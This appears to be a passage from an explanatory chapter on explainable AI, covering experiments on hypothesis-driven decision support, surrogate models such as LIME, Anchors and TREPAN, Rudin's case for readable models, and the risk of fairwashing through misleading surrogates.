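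Participants divided 100 points between the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers used a Brier score to measure how well people's confidence matched their results. The score is the average of (C − A)², where C is a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and A is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. For the groups that did not see a recommendation, over-reliance means giving the same answer as the model when the model was wrong, and under-reliance means giving a different answer when the model was right.

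| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for one unnamed price | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the task (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better Brier scores than either of the others. It relied on wrong answers much less than the recommendation group did, but rejected right ones somewhat more often. The groups' times did not differ significantly.

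The Brier scores were poor in all three groups. Someone who always put 50 points on their chosen answer would score 0.25 whether they were right or wrong, so confidence was a bad guide to accuracy even in the best group. This is partly because Le and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult. They chose six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong, and did not tell participants how often it was wrong.

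That choice favours any design that makes people follow the model less. At the rates in the table, if people made 100 decisions with a model that was right half the time, hypothesis-driven support would prevent about 10 cases of over-reliance and add about 3 of under-reliance. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, it would prevent about 2 and add about 6. The two effects cancel when the model is right about 76 per cent of the time, though this figure is only a rough guide because people might behave differently with a better model. The experiment does not show that hypothesis-driven support would help with a model that is usually right.

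The hypothesis-driven group also had more information, since it saw evidence on three prices while the others saw evidence on one. The second group helps separate this from the effect of withholding the answer. Over-reliance was about as low there as in the hypothesis-driven group, so withholding the answer may be enough to reduce it. But the Brier score improved only when people also saw evidence on the other prices. A fourth group that saw the recommendation and the evidence on all three prices might have done just as well, or better. Without such a group, the experiment can't show that people are better off not seeing the model's answer.

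In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those with hypothesis-driven support mentioned the evidence more often than the others, who tended to reason from the facts about the house. Some noticed that the evidence for two prices was about equally strong and realised that the model was uncertain. But the evidence could mislead them. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium, but the price was high. The evidence comes from the same model that would otherwise make the recommendation, so when the model is badly wrong, the evidence is likely to be wrong too.

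### Applying it to skin cancer

Le and colleagues expected more interesting results with more than three options, and skin lesions, as in Miller's example, have seven possible diagnoses. In a follow-up paper, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built a working version called EvaSKan. A user uploads a magnified picture of a lesion and selects a diagnosis, and the tool shows the evidence for and against that diagnosis.

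Individual pixels would make poor evidence, so the tool looks for concepts in the picture. In one version, these are 12 named signs, such as a blue-whitish veil or irregular streaks, which the software finds with concept activation vectors, the method Kim and colleagues used to test for stripes. In the other version, the software finds recurring visual features by itself and labels them only by number. The user must work out what "Feature 3" means from a marked area in the picture and five other pictures with the same feature. Both versions then calculate a weight of evidence for each concept and diagnosis.

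The researchers replaced the last stage of an ordinary image classifier with these weights, then checked whether the tool still classified lesions well. They tested three networks on 140 test pictures, 20 for each diagnosis. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a disease a classifier finds with how often it is right when it reports that disease. With the best network, the original classifier scored 80.3, the version with numbered features 80.6 and the version with named signs 79.5. With the other two networks, both versions scored 1 to 4 points below the original.

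Le and colleagues take these scores to indicate that the evidence is accurate. The scores do show that reducing a picture to a few concepts loses little accuracy, but a classifier can reach the right diagnosis from concepts it has misidentified. The main set of pictures had no labels for the 12 signs, so the researchers trained the concept vectors on a different set and could not check directly whether a lesion had irregular streaks when the tool reported them. They also did not test whether the tool helps anyone diagnose skin cancer, and they left gathering specialists' opinions to future work.

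*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes another skin-cancer prototype, which lets the user correct the evidence. The tool marks the signs it has found on the picture and suggests diagnoses. If a doctor changes one of the signs, the suggested diagnoses change. Doctors can also add their own diagnoses and move evidence from one side to the other. This design is closer to the data/frame theory, in which people question the data as well as the frame. It would also let a doctor deal with the misidentified streaks.

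### Do recommendations change how much evidence people need?

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied both the number and the kinds of mistakes people make. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets came from puzzles like those in a British quiz show and included misleading words. GPT-4 provided the AI assistance, which the researchers arranged to be right 70 per cent of the time. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without.

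The study compared five groups. The first had no AI, and the second saw only a recommendation. The third saw a recommendation, an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. The fourth saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations. The fifth, hypothesis-driven group could explore the evidence and the uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the hypothesis-driven group took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw only a recommendation. In the house-price experiment, the approach had improved Brier scores without taking more time. The AI's accuracy may partly explain why the results differed. If the AI were right 70 per cent of the time and people relied on it at the rates seen in the house-price experiment, hypothesis-driven support would have only a small advantage, preventing about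 6 errors and adding about 5 in every 100 decisions.

Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. A hit is reporting a theme that is present, and a false alarm is reporting one that isn't. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is high when hits are common and false alarms are rare. The criterion, c, is how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. It is 0 for someone who misses themes as often as they raise false alarms, and positive for someone more cautious.

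The groups differed significantly in criterion but not in sensitivity. The criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation than without AI, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower when people could also explore other interpretations. In the hypothesis-driven group it was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. The people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between practice and test, while the hypothesis-driven group did not.

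Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. Their example is a forensic analyst who starts to accept weaker evidence of guilt because the software has suggested a match. This lower threshold would lead to more false accusations, even if the analyst's overall accuracy stayed the same.

Whether the shift was a bias depends on where the threshold should have been. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious. At that criterion, someone with a sensitivity of 1 would find about 25 per cent of the themes that are present and raise false alarms on 5 per cent of the sets without one. Lowering the criterion by 0.19 raises those figures to 32 and 7 per cent. If half the sets contained the theme and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the lower threshold would be better, with 62 per cent of answers correct instead of 60. All the groups that saw recommendations were still more cautious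 than neutral. The study shows that recommendations moved people away from the threshold they would have used alone, but not that their own threshold was better.

The paper's claim about the two designs also requires comparing them directly, but the paper compares each only with the group that had no AI. One group can differ significantly from a control group, and another not, without the two differing significantly from each other. The criterion was 0.10 lower with a plain recommendation than with hypothesis-driven support. Assuming groups of similar size, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.06, as it was for the other comparisons, so the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96. For recommendations with explanations, the difference is 0.25, or about four standard errors. There is therefore good evidence that recommendations with explanations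 lower the criterion more than hypothesis-driven support does, but weaker evidence that plain recommendations do.

Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. But the participants were members of the public whose expertise was in word puzzles, so it would be risky to assume the same of forensic analysts.

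### Clinicians who decide first

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed specialists at a Norwegian hospital using an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians usually cannot make a confident diagnosis until a child is one or two, and they rely heavily on experience that they find hard to put into words. Over 18 months, the researchers studied the development team and three clinicians, who tried the system on nine infants. The hospital let the team show the system's prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

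The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model. The clinicians could not say what they wanted when asked, so the developers showed them only predictions and waited for questions. The second infant had a predicted risk of 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to see the child again in three months. One clinician, called Hanne in the paper, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

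The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same thing, so the developers built a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of the recording. With the third infant, the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but on its own is usually a coincidence.

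The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The system predicted a risk of 76 per cent, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

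Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI because the clinicians could check the predictions against their own judgement. Unlike the system Miller proposed, this one gave a single risk score and did not set out evidence for and against other possibilities. In practice, it was closer to asking people to decide before they see a recommendation. The study examines whether the clinicians trusted the system and does not measure whether it made them more accurate. Two of its authors were informants in the study, and one of them may profit if the system goes on sale.

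The researchers warn that the graph could create an illusion of understanding. It shows when the predicted risk was high, but the clinicians have to supply the reason. Hanne could see a clenched fist in the last 30 seconds and conclude that the fist raised the predicted risk, when the cause might have been something else. Clinicians who believe that a system reasons as they do may give its predictions too much weight. To find out whether the fist mattered, someone would have to test that hypothesis, for example by running the model on similar videos in which the infant's hand is open.

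### Evidence about evidence

Weight of evidence connects each observation directly to a hypothesis, but real arguments often have more steps. Ana's single year in her job might suggest that she won't repay, but this evidence is weaker if she left her last job for a promotion. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such cases with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that calculates how strong a claim is from the arguments for and against it.

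In their scheme, every hypothesis and piece of evidence is a point in a network, with an initial weight between 0 and 1 for how plausible or important it is before the others are considered. An arrow from one point to another shows that the first supports or attacks the second, and the arrow's weight shows how strongly. Software then raises or lowers each point's strength according to its supporters and attackers, and ranks the hypotheses by their final strength.

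The example has symptoms at the bottom, diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. A diagnosis such as viral pneumonia is both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence for a treatment. If every initial weight is 0.5 and every arrow has full strength, one calculation method gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each, and an inhaler-type drug that opens the airways a strength of 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight, or add a symptom or an arrow, and see how the ranking changes.

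Yin and colleagues list properties that a ranking of hypotheses should have. For example, new evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with the same evidence and initial weights should rank equally. Several existing calculation methods have these properties, but it is unclear whether they are also robust, meaning that a small change in a weight does not rearrange the whole ranking. Robustness matters because many of the weights would be rough estimates.

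The network is more flexible than a sum of weights, but its numbers are harder to interpret. A likelihood ratio of 3 describes how often something happens, so the lender could check it against its records. A strength of 0.40 is not a probability, and it depends on both the calculation method and the weights people choose. The proposal also assumes that someone has already built the network correctly, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that doing so is a major difficulty. Language models might help to extract the arguments, but they can invent evidence. Users who are free to change the network can also distort its results, deliberately or by mistake.

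Ranking the hypotheses also puts one option first, which evaluative AI was supposed to avoid. Yin and colleagues say that a ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. But Miller warned in 2023 that showing probabilities for the options could make people fixate on the most likely one, as a recommendation does. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same network and showing the ranking to only one. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal with users.

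## How is a simplified predictor of a system built?

Evidence about whether Ana would repay a loan does not tell anyone what the lender's model will do with the next application. A broker who sends the lender fifty clients a month may care only about that, and may want a rule short enough to remember. Such a rule is a surrogate, and most methods for building one follow the same steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
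2. Run the system on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a few rules, to those outputs.
4. Compare the simple model with the system on fresh inputs.

Step 3 fits the surrogate to the system's outputs, whereas ordinary machine learning fits a model to the true answers. If the lender approves applicant C and C then defaults, a model of repayment should learn from the default, but a surrogate should still output "approve" for C. This is why Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes surrogates as models of models.

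The fourth step measures fidelity. If f is the system, s is the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, then

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[ s(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests R², roughly the share of the variation in the system's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

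A surrogate can have high fidelity to a system that is often wrong. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, trained a model on prostate cancer data that scored an F1 of 0.75 against the true answers. The tree they extracted from it scored 0.90 against the model's outputs. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted the true answers less accurately than the network did. Some also did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

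### Four surrogates for the lender's model

Suppose the broker tries the rule "approve if g is at least 30". It matches the lender's model on seven of the ten applicants and fails on B, E and I. The earlier one-rule surrogate, "approve if t is at least 2", fails only on C and D. A tree with two splits refuses anyone with less than two years in the job and approves the others if their g is at least 20. This corrects D, so the tree matches on nine. A third split, which approves people with less than two years if their g is at least 40, corrects C as well and makes the tree identical to the lender's model.

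The last column below shows the same surrogates' fidelity on different inputs, with g spread evenly from 0 to 60 and t from 0 to 6.

| Approve if | Splits | Fidelity, ten applicants | Fidelity, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| g ≥ 30 | 1 | 70% | 83% |
| t ≥ 2 | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| t ≥ 2 and g ≥ 20 | 2 | 90% | 89% |
| t ≥ 2 and g ≥ 20, or t < 2 and g ≥ 40 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The order of the two short rules has reversed. The rule about time in the job fails for everyone with a long-held job and a g below 20, and the even spread contains many more such people than the table does. If all the broker's clients had a g of at least 20 but below 40, the same rule would never fail. A surrogate's fidelity of 80 per cent therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

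The predictor also needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to build it. Otherwise, the broker could write down "approve B, C, F, H and I, and refuse everyone else", which matches the model on all ten applicants but would refuse every new client.

### Weighing mismatch against length

Each extra split raises fidelity in this example, but it also gives the broker more to remember. *Annexe 3* calls the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, since a surrogate has to be simple enough to understand and complex enough to capture what the system does. Many methods handle it by minimising a sum of two parts:

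Σ π(z) ( f(z) − s(z) )² + Ω(s)

The first part adds up the mismatch between the system and the surrogate over the chosen inputs z. Each mismatch is weighted by π(z), which is larger for inputs near the case to be explained. The second part, Ω(s), is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of splits in a tree.

A common choice of weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from z to the case of interest and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If Ana is the case, distance is measured as in the search for her counterfactuals, and σ is 2, then applicant E has a weight of 0.78 and applicant D has a weight of 0.0005. The rule about time in the job fails on 5 per cent of the total weight, down from 20 per cent with equal weights, so it is a much better guide to people like Ana than to applicants in general. The rule "g is at least 30" fails on 46 per cent, up from 30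 per cent with equal weights.

A surrogate fitted with weights like these is local, while one fitted to inputs from the whole range is global. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of local surrogates report how they defined the neighbourhood and for what share of test cases the local fit was acceptable.

The penalty matters just as much. With equal weights over the ten applicants again and a penalty of 0.05 per split, the trees with one, two and three splits have totals of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, so the procedure selects the three-split tree. With a penalty of 0.15 per split, the totals are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and it selects the one-split tree. The right penalty cannot be determined from the lender's data, because it depends on how much complexity the reader can cope with. Páez thinks that only user studies can determine when a tree is too large to be a simple model.

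### LIME: a linear model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME first makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing. It runs the classifier on every copy and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then selects a limited number of words, ten in most of the experiments, and fits a linear model with a coefficient for each word. For pictures, the software greys out patches instead of removing words.

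LIME produces a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. These weights are also a feature attribution, so LIME uses a surrogate to produce a factual explanation. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanation of one of the classifier's outputs listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

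A linear model can only add up the effects of separate words. Suppose a film review contains the phrase "not bad", and a classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.3 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.5 with neither. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is

0.25 + 0.3 × (not) + 0.1 × (bad)

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Both words get positive weights, although either one alone makes the review look worse. The fit is off by 0.25 on every version. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a model behaves like this near the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

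"Why Should I Trust You?" also reports a test of LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words each output depended on were known. LIME's explanations included more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is a good result, but the measure did not penalize explanations for also listing irrelevant words.

To show how the whole model behaves, the software can choose a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important words with little repetition. The reader still has to judge how far each explanation applies to other cases.

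### Anchors: a rule that states where it applies

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the linear model with an if-then rule that has explicit limits. For the film review, the rule might be that the classifier's output is positive whenever "not" and "bad" both appear. A reader can then tell that the rule does not cover a review with only one of these words.

An anchor for a case x is a rule A that x satisfies and for which

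P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95

Here z is a randomly altered version of the case. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and 0.95 is the threshold the researchers used. A rule's coverage is the probability that an altered version satisfies it. For text, the software keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with similar words that are the same part of speech. For tables, it keeps the values in the rule and draws the rest of the row from real data.

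With the ten applicants as the source of altered versions, the candidate rules for Ana's refusal are as follows.

| Refuse if | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| t < 2 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| g < 40 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| t < 2 and g < 40 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4 |

Only the last rule reaches the threshold. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage and returns the one with the widest coverage among those that reach the threshold.

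Four matches out of four are too few for the software to accept a rule, because a rule with a true precision of 90 per cent would produce that result about two times in three. For a rule with a true precision of 95 per cent, the chance of getting only matches does not fall below 1 in 20 until the 59th draw. The software therefore keeps drawing altered versions until there is enough statistical confidence that a candidate passes or fails. It uses most of these draws on candidates that are hard to separate, which reduces how often it has to run the model.

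In tests on data about income, reoffending and loans, anchors had an average precision of 93 to nearly 100 per cent on new cases, and an average coverage of 1 to 29 per cent. One anchor for a loan model was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". But a case near the model's decision boundary can need a very long rule. The income model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over 50,000 dollars, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and marital status, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

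Several anchors together can cover more of a model than one can. For one model that predicts reoffending, a single anchor covered about 5 per cent of cases on average, while a set of ten, which the software chose so that they complemented each other, together covered about half.

### Decision trees for the whole model

A global surrogate gives an output for every input. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a neural network's answers. Ordinary tree-building software divides the training examples at every split, so it has few left for choosing the lower splits. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples that satisfy all the conditions higher up the branch and running the network on them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split.

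TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, then expands the branch with the highest score. Suppose it has split the evenly spread applicants at two years in the job. Two-thirds of them have two years or more. The tree approves all of these but the model refuses a third, so that branch scores 0.22. The other branch scores 0.11. TREPAN would expand the first branch, producing the two-split tree in the earlier table.

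TREPAN can also use splits of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The lender's whole model fits in one such split: approve if at least two of t ≥ 2, g ≥ 20 and g ≥ 40 are true. This surrogate has the fewest splits of all, but it still contains three conditions. On heart-disease data, Craven and Shavlik found that TREPAN's trees had fewer splits on average than those of a standard method called C4.5 (12 against 18), but more conditions (21 against 18).

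TREPAN stops when nearly all the examples in each branch have the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit. With a limit of 15 splits, its trees had a fidelity of 86 to 96 per cent on four data sets. They were also more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, TREPAN's trees were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for C4.5's trees and 85 per cent for the networks. Imitating a good model can produce a better small model than learning from the true answers, although the linear surrogates in *Faithful to What?* show that it doesn't always.

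One weakness of TREPAN is that it generates each feature's value separately. For the lender, this could pair H's surplus of 60 thousand with J's zero years in the job, even if such applicants are very rare. Bastani and colleagues instead model the training data as a mixture of clusters and draw new inputs from it, which preserves some of the links between features. They then extend each branch using new inputs that satisfy its conditions, much as TREPAN does.

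Their trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, another standard method, in all 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. They were also more stable. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model using 2,000 inputs per split, two trees had the same split in 52 per cent of the corresponding places on average. With 20,000 inputs, this rose to 67 per cent. The figures for an older method were 22 and 25 per cent respectively. Even at 67 per cent, a third of the splits can differ from one extraction to the next, so the exact position of a single split deserves little weight.

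*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies a similar method, TREPAC, to early BERT-type language models and adds a guarantee. If the software uses enough examples and the tree disagrees with the model on few enough of them, the tree's overall rate of disagreement is very likely to be below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the distribution that generated the examples.

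### Surrogates for agents

Recent work has extended these methods to agents, which choose a series of actions. An agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets, so researchers usually record those situations rather than inventing inputs. *ORCAID* (2026) records the states an agent visits, groups similar ones and adds small random changes to produce more inputs. It then fits a tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch and merges the branches into rules.

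Such surrogates can become very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 splits when the longest branch has 15 splits, and about 4,200 when it has 20. Nobody could understand a whole tree of that size, though a person could trace a single decision through at most 15 or 20 splits. Software can still use the tree to check a controller's properties.

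A smaller surrogate can be more faithful than a larger one. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) fitted two surrogates to an agent that reconfigures a power grid. A tree with 199 nodes (splits and endpoints) matched the agent's preferred action in 78 per cent of test states, while a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched it in 63 per cent. This is probably because the training labels were random draws from the agent's possible actions, and the larger surrogate averaged over inconsistent labels.

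The form of a surrogate can matter more than its size. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) studied simulated creatures that look for grass. One formula predicted that a creature would move left, up or right, towards the most grass, unless its age was a larger number than all three grass amounts, in which case it would move down. The formula was wrong about 3 of 512 actions. A decision tree would need many splits to compare the same four numbers, because each ordinary split compares one number with a fixed threshold.

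A surrogate can also leave difficult cases to the original system. The tree in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) learns from a language model that supervises another system. It starts with short rules and adds a condition only when the language model contradicts one of them. The tree acts on a rule without consulting the language model only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes related hybrids and measures the share of cases that the simple part handles. For the lender, a hybrid could approve everyone with a g of at least 40, refuse everyone below 20, and run the original model on the rest.

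### Surrogates for language models

Language models increasingly judge text, for example by deciding whether a request is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules that predict these judgements from concepts in the text, such as "harmful if this concept is present, even if those others are too". For one safety model, the rules' fidelity was 98 per cent on one data set and 71 per cent on another, so high fidelity on one data set doesn't show how well the rules predict the model elsewhere.

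*J-Miner* (2026) recovers rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. It looks for the fewest variables that keep disagreement with the model within a set limit, rather than penalizing complexity. If the same approach were applied to splits in the loan example, a limit of 20 per cent would give one split, 10 per cent two, and zero three. For a real language model, the search may miss a shorter set of rules, so its result shows only how many variables are enough.

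Some surrogates are built to save computing time rather than to help a reader understand the system. *Indirect tipping* (2026) simulates large populations of language-model agents that choose between a few words. For each possible state of an agent's memory, it records in a table the probability that the language model would choose each word. The simulated agents then draw their choices from the table, so the language model doesn't have to generate any text. The table applies only to that language model and that set of words.

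Researchers who cannot inspect a company's model sometimes study an open one instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with eleven models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. The open model is a surrogate because researchers can look inside it, not because it is simple, and they do not fit it to the other model's outputs.

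Chlenski and colleagues compared how strongly each model favoured yes over no on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much each removal changed that preference. For the typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing a sentence on one model accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the effects on the other. Some of the agreement on preferences arose because both models tended to answer correctly. Among questions with the same correct answer, the 72 per cent fell to between 41 and 50 per cent, about the same as for the removals.

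The results also varied with the task and the passage. On a set of sentence-completion puzzles, the figure for preferences was only 22 per cent. An open Qwen model correctly identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time when a single sentence strongly supported the Qwen model's own answer, and 47 per cent of the time for other passages. Anyone using an open model as a surrogate therefore needs to test it on the kinds of question and claim they care about. This test is impossible for some closed models. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because their providers do not reveal the probabilities that the comparison requires.

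## When does a simplified predictor mislead?

A broker who relied on the rule "approve if g is at least 30" would tell Ana that she needs another 5 thousand. The lender's model would still refuse her even with that money, because with one year in the job she needs a g of 40. A broker who relied on "approve if t is at least 2" would correctly tell her that a second year is enough, but would wrongly say that money makes no difference. The model would approve her today if her g were 40. Both rules correctly predict her refusal, and the rule about time in the job has the higher fidelity on the ten applicants (80 per cent against 70).

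Fidelity measures how often a surrogate matches the model on tested inputs. A counterfactual concerns a different input, such as Ana with a g of 30, which may not have been tested, so even a surrogate that matches the model on every tested case can lead to bad advice. For example, a three-split tree with a cut-off of 36 instead of 40 would still match the model on all ten applicants, but Ana would conclude from it that a g of 36 is enough, and the model would refuse her at that value.

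Advice from a surrogate is also especially likely to fail, because the smallest change that flips the surrogate's output stops at the surrogate's own boundary, where it often disagrees with the system. The rule on g is wrong only for applicants whose g is between 20 and 40. With applicants spread evenly as before, it gives the wrong result for about 17 per cent of them overall, but for about 33 per cent of those whose g has just reached the rule's boundary of 30.

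### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not rely on surrogates at all for high-stakes decisions.

1. If a simple model matched a black box on every input, people could use the simple model and discard the black box.
2. A simple model of a black box that people really need must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
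3. Someone who reads an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones, so they cannot trust it, and cannot trust the black box either.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, a model that people can read predicts about as well as a black box.
5. People who make such decisions should therefore use readable models.

The claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for models that are too complicated to read. But Rudin also counts a model as a black box if a company keeps it secret, as the lender does. The three-split tree matches the lender's model perfectly. An outsider who found that tree would have a surrogate with no errors, although they could not be sure without testing every kind of applicant.

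Rudin's example for the third step is a surrogate that matches the model it explains 90 per cent of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. This average does not show where the errors are. The two-split tree also scores 90 per cent on the ten applicants, but it is wrong only about people with under two years in the job and a g of at least 40. If Ana knew this, she could trust its prediction for her. If she knew only the average, Rudin's worry would be justified. Even then, it would not follow that she could not trust the lender's model, since she might judge that model by how well it has predicted repayment.

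Rudin's main evidence for the fourth step is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. The program CORELS produced a list of three rules for the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset.

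Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Räz adds that a readable model that predicts less well is less true in one respect, because it captures less of what happens in the world. He cites recent results suggesting that readable models do about as well on data in tables, the kind lenders have. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

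Rudin also objects that even a surrogate that is nearly always right can use different inputs from the model it imitates. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A surrogate could therefore predict their outputs fairly well from race, and a defendant might read that the model predicts he will be arrested because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may still be unfair to black defendants, but the linear model could not show which inputs COMPAS used. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

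### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

The builder of a surrogate may also intend to mislead. *Fairwashing* (2019) considers a company that explains an unfair model with a surrogate chosen to look fair. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that closely match the black box and also satisfy a fairness requirement. Experiments on real data showed that this is feasible for explaining both whole models and single decisions.

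In the loan example, suppose the five applicants with under two years in the job have all recently returned from parental leave, and the other five have not. The lender's model approves one of the returners and four of the others, a gap of 60 percentage points in approval rates.

| Approve if | Fidelity | Returners approved | Others approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g ≥ 30 | 70% | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 points |
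| t ≥ 2 | 80% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100 points |
| t ≥ 2 and g ≥ 20 | 90% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80 points |

A lender that wanted to look fair would publish the rule on g. That rule treats the two groups equally and is right for seven in ten applicants, so the lender could present it as a reasonable approximation.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring this risk by calculating how fair or unfair a high-fidelity surrogate could look. In the loan example, each mismatch can change the gap by at most 20 points. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity must therefore show a gap of at least 40 points, while one with 70 per cent fidelity could show any gap from 0 to 100. An auditor who insisted on 90 per cent would see that the lender treats the groups differently, at least if the ten applicants were typical.

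Aïvodji and colleagues also found that misleading surrogates can justify decisions about people who were not in the data used to build them. A surrogate built for one black box can also justify the decisions of another. They conclude that fairwashing would be hard to detect in practice. A company may not need a special algorithm for fairwashing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that existing explanation methods often disagree, so a company could report whichever explanation hides its bias.

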